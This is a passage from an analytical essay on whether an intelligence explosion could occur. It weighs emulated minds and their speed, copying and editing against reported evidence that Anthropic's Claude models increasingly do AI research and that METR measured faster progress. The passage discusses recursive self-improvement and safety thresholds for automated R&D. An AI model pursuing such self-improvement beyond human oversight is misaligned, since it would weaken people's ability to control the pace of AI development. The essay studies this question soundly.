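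The need to wait also undermines an argument that speed alone could produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and later marked obsolete. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of work, so once machines do the work, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, then six months, then three months. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. But if each new chip also takes six months to manufacture, the interval between doublings can't fall below six months, so speed would grow very fast without becoming infinite.

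Anthropic's own staff have met a milder version of the problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the AI agents that employees direct were working six hours for every hour their human colleagues worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the same study found that agents spend about 80 percent of a session waiting for a person to respond. By Amdahl's law, an agent that thought infinitely fast would finish such a session only 1.25 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company had found that the same law applied to its programming, where people could not review code as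 fast as the model wrote it.

This bottleneck would slow a team of emulations much less, because the reviewers could also be emulations running at the same speed. The team would still have to wait for the outside world.

Copying also helps, because if one copy of the translator spends a year learning Finnish, her employer can then make a thousand copies who know it. But copies of one person share her blind spots, so they are better suited to work that can be divided up than to a problem she has failed to solve. Copies of many different people would have fewer blind spots in common.

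Hanson told Chalmers that superintelligence was hardly remarkable, because rising IQ scores and the growth of culture would produce it anyway. Chalmers replied that this would take too long. At three points a decade, scores would rise by only 90 points in 300 years. But a community running 1,000 times as fast as people would live through 300 years in less than four months. Copied adults would not be raising children, so the rise in IQ scores would not carry over to them, but some of the cultural growth might.

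Chalmers did not count speed alone as intelligence, though he thought the distinction might matter little in practice. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and thought it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. At a million times human speed, five years of thought would take a little over two and a half minutes. But the comparison overstates what speed alone could do, because the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on factories to make uranium and plutonium, and thinking faster would not have built those in a second.

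### Selecting and editing minds

A laboratory could also choose whom to copy. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of a hundred people chosen at random will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten thousand about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Each hundredfold increase in candidates brings a smaller gain than the last. Selection can never reach AI+ either, because AI+ is by definition more intelligent than the most intelligent human, who is the best anyone could scan.

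A laboratory could also select among a copy's ideas. It could restore the same saved state a thousand times, let each run vary slightly by chance, and keep whichever run solved the problem. This works well when someone can check an answer quickly, as with a mathematical proof, but badly for tasks such as writing a good novel, where judging a thousand attempts might be harder than writing one.

To get past the human maximum, the laboratory has to change the emulation itself. It can do this blindly, by altering some synapses at random, testing the result and keeping any change that helps. Evolution produced human intelligence in much this way, without a theory of intelligence. So improving a mind does not strictly require such a theory, although the critics' case mostly depends on the premise that it does. It is much less clear whether the blind method would work in a reasonable time.

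The time needed to improve an emulation by trial and error depends on how rare helpful edits are and how many computers are testing them. Suppose, for example, that one random edit in a million makes an emulation 0.1 percent better, and that testing each edit takes a week of the emulation's life. At 1,000 times human speed, that week lasts ten minutes. A single computer would need about nineteen years to find one improvement, but ten thousand computers would find one every seventeen hours. At that rate, they would double the emulation's ability in about sixteen months, after about seven hundred improvements, each building on the last. If only one edit in a billion helps, the same doubling would take more than a thousand years.

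Nobody knows the real proportion, and the example optimistically assumes that a single test would reveal the improvement. If scores vary by 5 percent from one run to the next, the laboratory would need about 20,000 runs of each version to tell a gain of 0.1 percent from luck. A short test can also miss harm caused by an edit. An edit that speeds up the translator's arithmetic might leave her unable to form friendships. She would also have to live with the millions of edits that failed.

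So the critics were wrong to think that a copied mind could be improved only with a theory of intelligence, though they might still be right in practice. Faster computers and more copies would certainly get more work out of human-level minds, perhaps far more. But only editing could make the minds themselves more intelligent, and there is no evidence yet that blind editing of a brain would succeed before somebody found a better method.

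### A method that scales

Engineers found a better method for artificial networks than blind editing, which tries one change at a time and waits for the result. To train a network, a computer measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, then uses calculus to work out, for every weight at once, which direction would reduce the error. It adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats this, typically many thousands of times. The engineers need to know how to measure the error, but not what any particular weight is for.

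This is an extendible method in Chalmers's sense. Engineers can make the network bigger, give it more examples or train it for longer, and it usually becomes more capable, although nobody has a theory that explains why it is intelligent. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that if machine learning produced AI, people would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process, and so reach AI+. People have been doing both since then, though opinions differ on whether any current model counts as AI by his definition.

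Language models arrived while brain emulation was still at the proof-of-concept stage. Goertzel had allowed for this, although his talking parrots were to learn from conversations in a virtual world, whereas language models learned mostly from text people had already written.

Someone might try to improve an emulation by training it in the same way. Jin and colleagues did something similar, keeping the fly's wiring and training everything else until their simulated fly walked well. But training needs a score to improve, and a fly's heading is much easier to score than a person's judgment. Training would also adjust the translator's synapses without regard to what they had stored. A laboratory that trained her emulation hard enough might produce a more capable system that had lost her memories, in which case there would have been little reason to start from her brain.

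### AI research done by AI

Trained AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which provides some evidence about whether each mind in a chain can improve the next. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering (which includes writing code and overseeing training).

In *AI is now building AI*, Raj describes an index that Anthropic published in September 2026 to measure how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It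 collaborated on or led more than 90 percent, and none had reached AL5.

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic built the index by gathering about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into a tree with 542 entries. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each one was. A model may overrate or underrate its own contribution, but the same bias in both months would not easily explain a rise from 1 percent to 26 percent.

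The index also does not measure how fast AI is improving. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else stayed the same, Anthropic would finish the same work about 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be lower, because supervising takes time, or higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining tasks.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the pace directly. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the results in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the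 company's computing power for training had not caused this, and thought that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR put AI's share at about 80 percent, with great uncertainty. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the overall pace could be 1.3 to 3 times that of March 2024 to October 2025. It warned that progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved in general.

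This last caveat matters for Chalmers's argument, which he had restated without the word "intelligence" for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. In this version, an explosion requires some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a connection between that ability and the ones people care about. METR's figures suggest that the ability to build models that do well on benchmarks may be improving itself. It is much less certain from these figures that scientific judgment, for example, is improving at the same rate.

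Employees' estimates were far higher than METR's. According to The Indian Express, those using the most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that AI made them about twelve times as productive on average. If both figures were accurate and referred to the same work, Amdahl's law would imply that nearly half of the original research time went on tasks that AI had not sped up at all. But the employees were describing one new model, while METR's estimate covers a year, and people using an impressive tool may overestimate how much it helps them.

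Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He said that publishing what was driving the acceleration could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

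Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress, and people who have seen the evidence disagree about when the company crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of November 10 in which Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In a document published a day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from the middle of July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement is not surprising. If AI accounts for 80 percent of an acceleration to 1.9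 times the old pace, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is close to a doubling, and the margin of error is wide.

### Whether the chain continues

A faster pace shows that one generation of models has helped to make the next, but not that the help will keep growing, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose a new generation takes twelve months, each generation makes research 50 percent faster, and each new step takes 20 percent more work than the last. The next generation will take 9.6 months and the one after that 7.7, and infinitely many generations would fit into five years if there were no physical limits. If each step instead takes 60 percent more work, the next generation will take 12.8 months and the one after that 13.7. In both cases, AI would be doing more and more of the research.

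These cases are hard to distinguish with METR's measurement, because it compares one period with another and does not follow a long series of generations. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. If that is right, it is the best evidence so far for something like Chalmers's proportionality thesis, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, but the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is more cautious and warns that such extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance.

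According to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Most of the acceleration came from researchers using models as assistants. This looks more like Goertzel's scientific community, with some artificial members, than a machine redesigning itself.

These systems have sped up the work of building better ones before surpassing people at every part of that work, which is enough to break McDermott's circle in practice. Chalmers had pointed out that a self-improving process could in principle start below the human level. He also thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people would lack the will to pursue it or would actively prevent it, and this possibility has become relevant too. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow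 down while METR was still carrying out its assessment.

The evidence gives moderate support to part of Kurzweil's conclusion. In 2005 he predicted that machines would help improve machines in ever faster cycles, and something like the beginning of that has happened, earlier in his sequence than he expected. One measured increase in pace is far from a singularity and can't confirm a date of 2045. The evidence gives almost no support to his argument, because the machines involved did not come from scanning brains.

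It also barely changes the prospects of a copied mind. Anthropic's models are improving because engineers can train a new one by a better method every few months. The translator got her abilities from a childhood and a career, and her emulation starts with those abilities already in place. To improve her the same way, someone would have to change how a brain learns and then raise a new mind that learns that way, which would no longer be copying.
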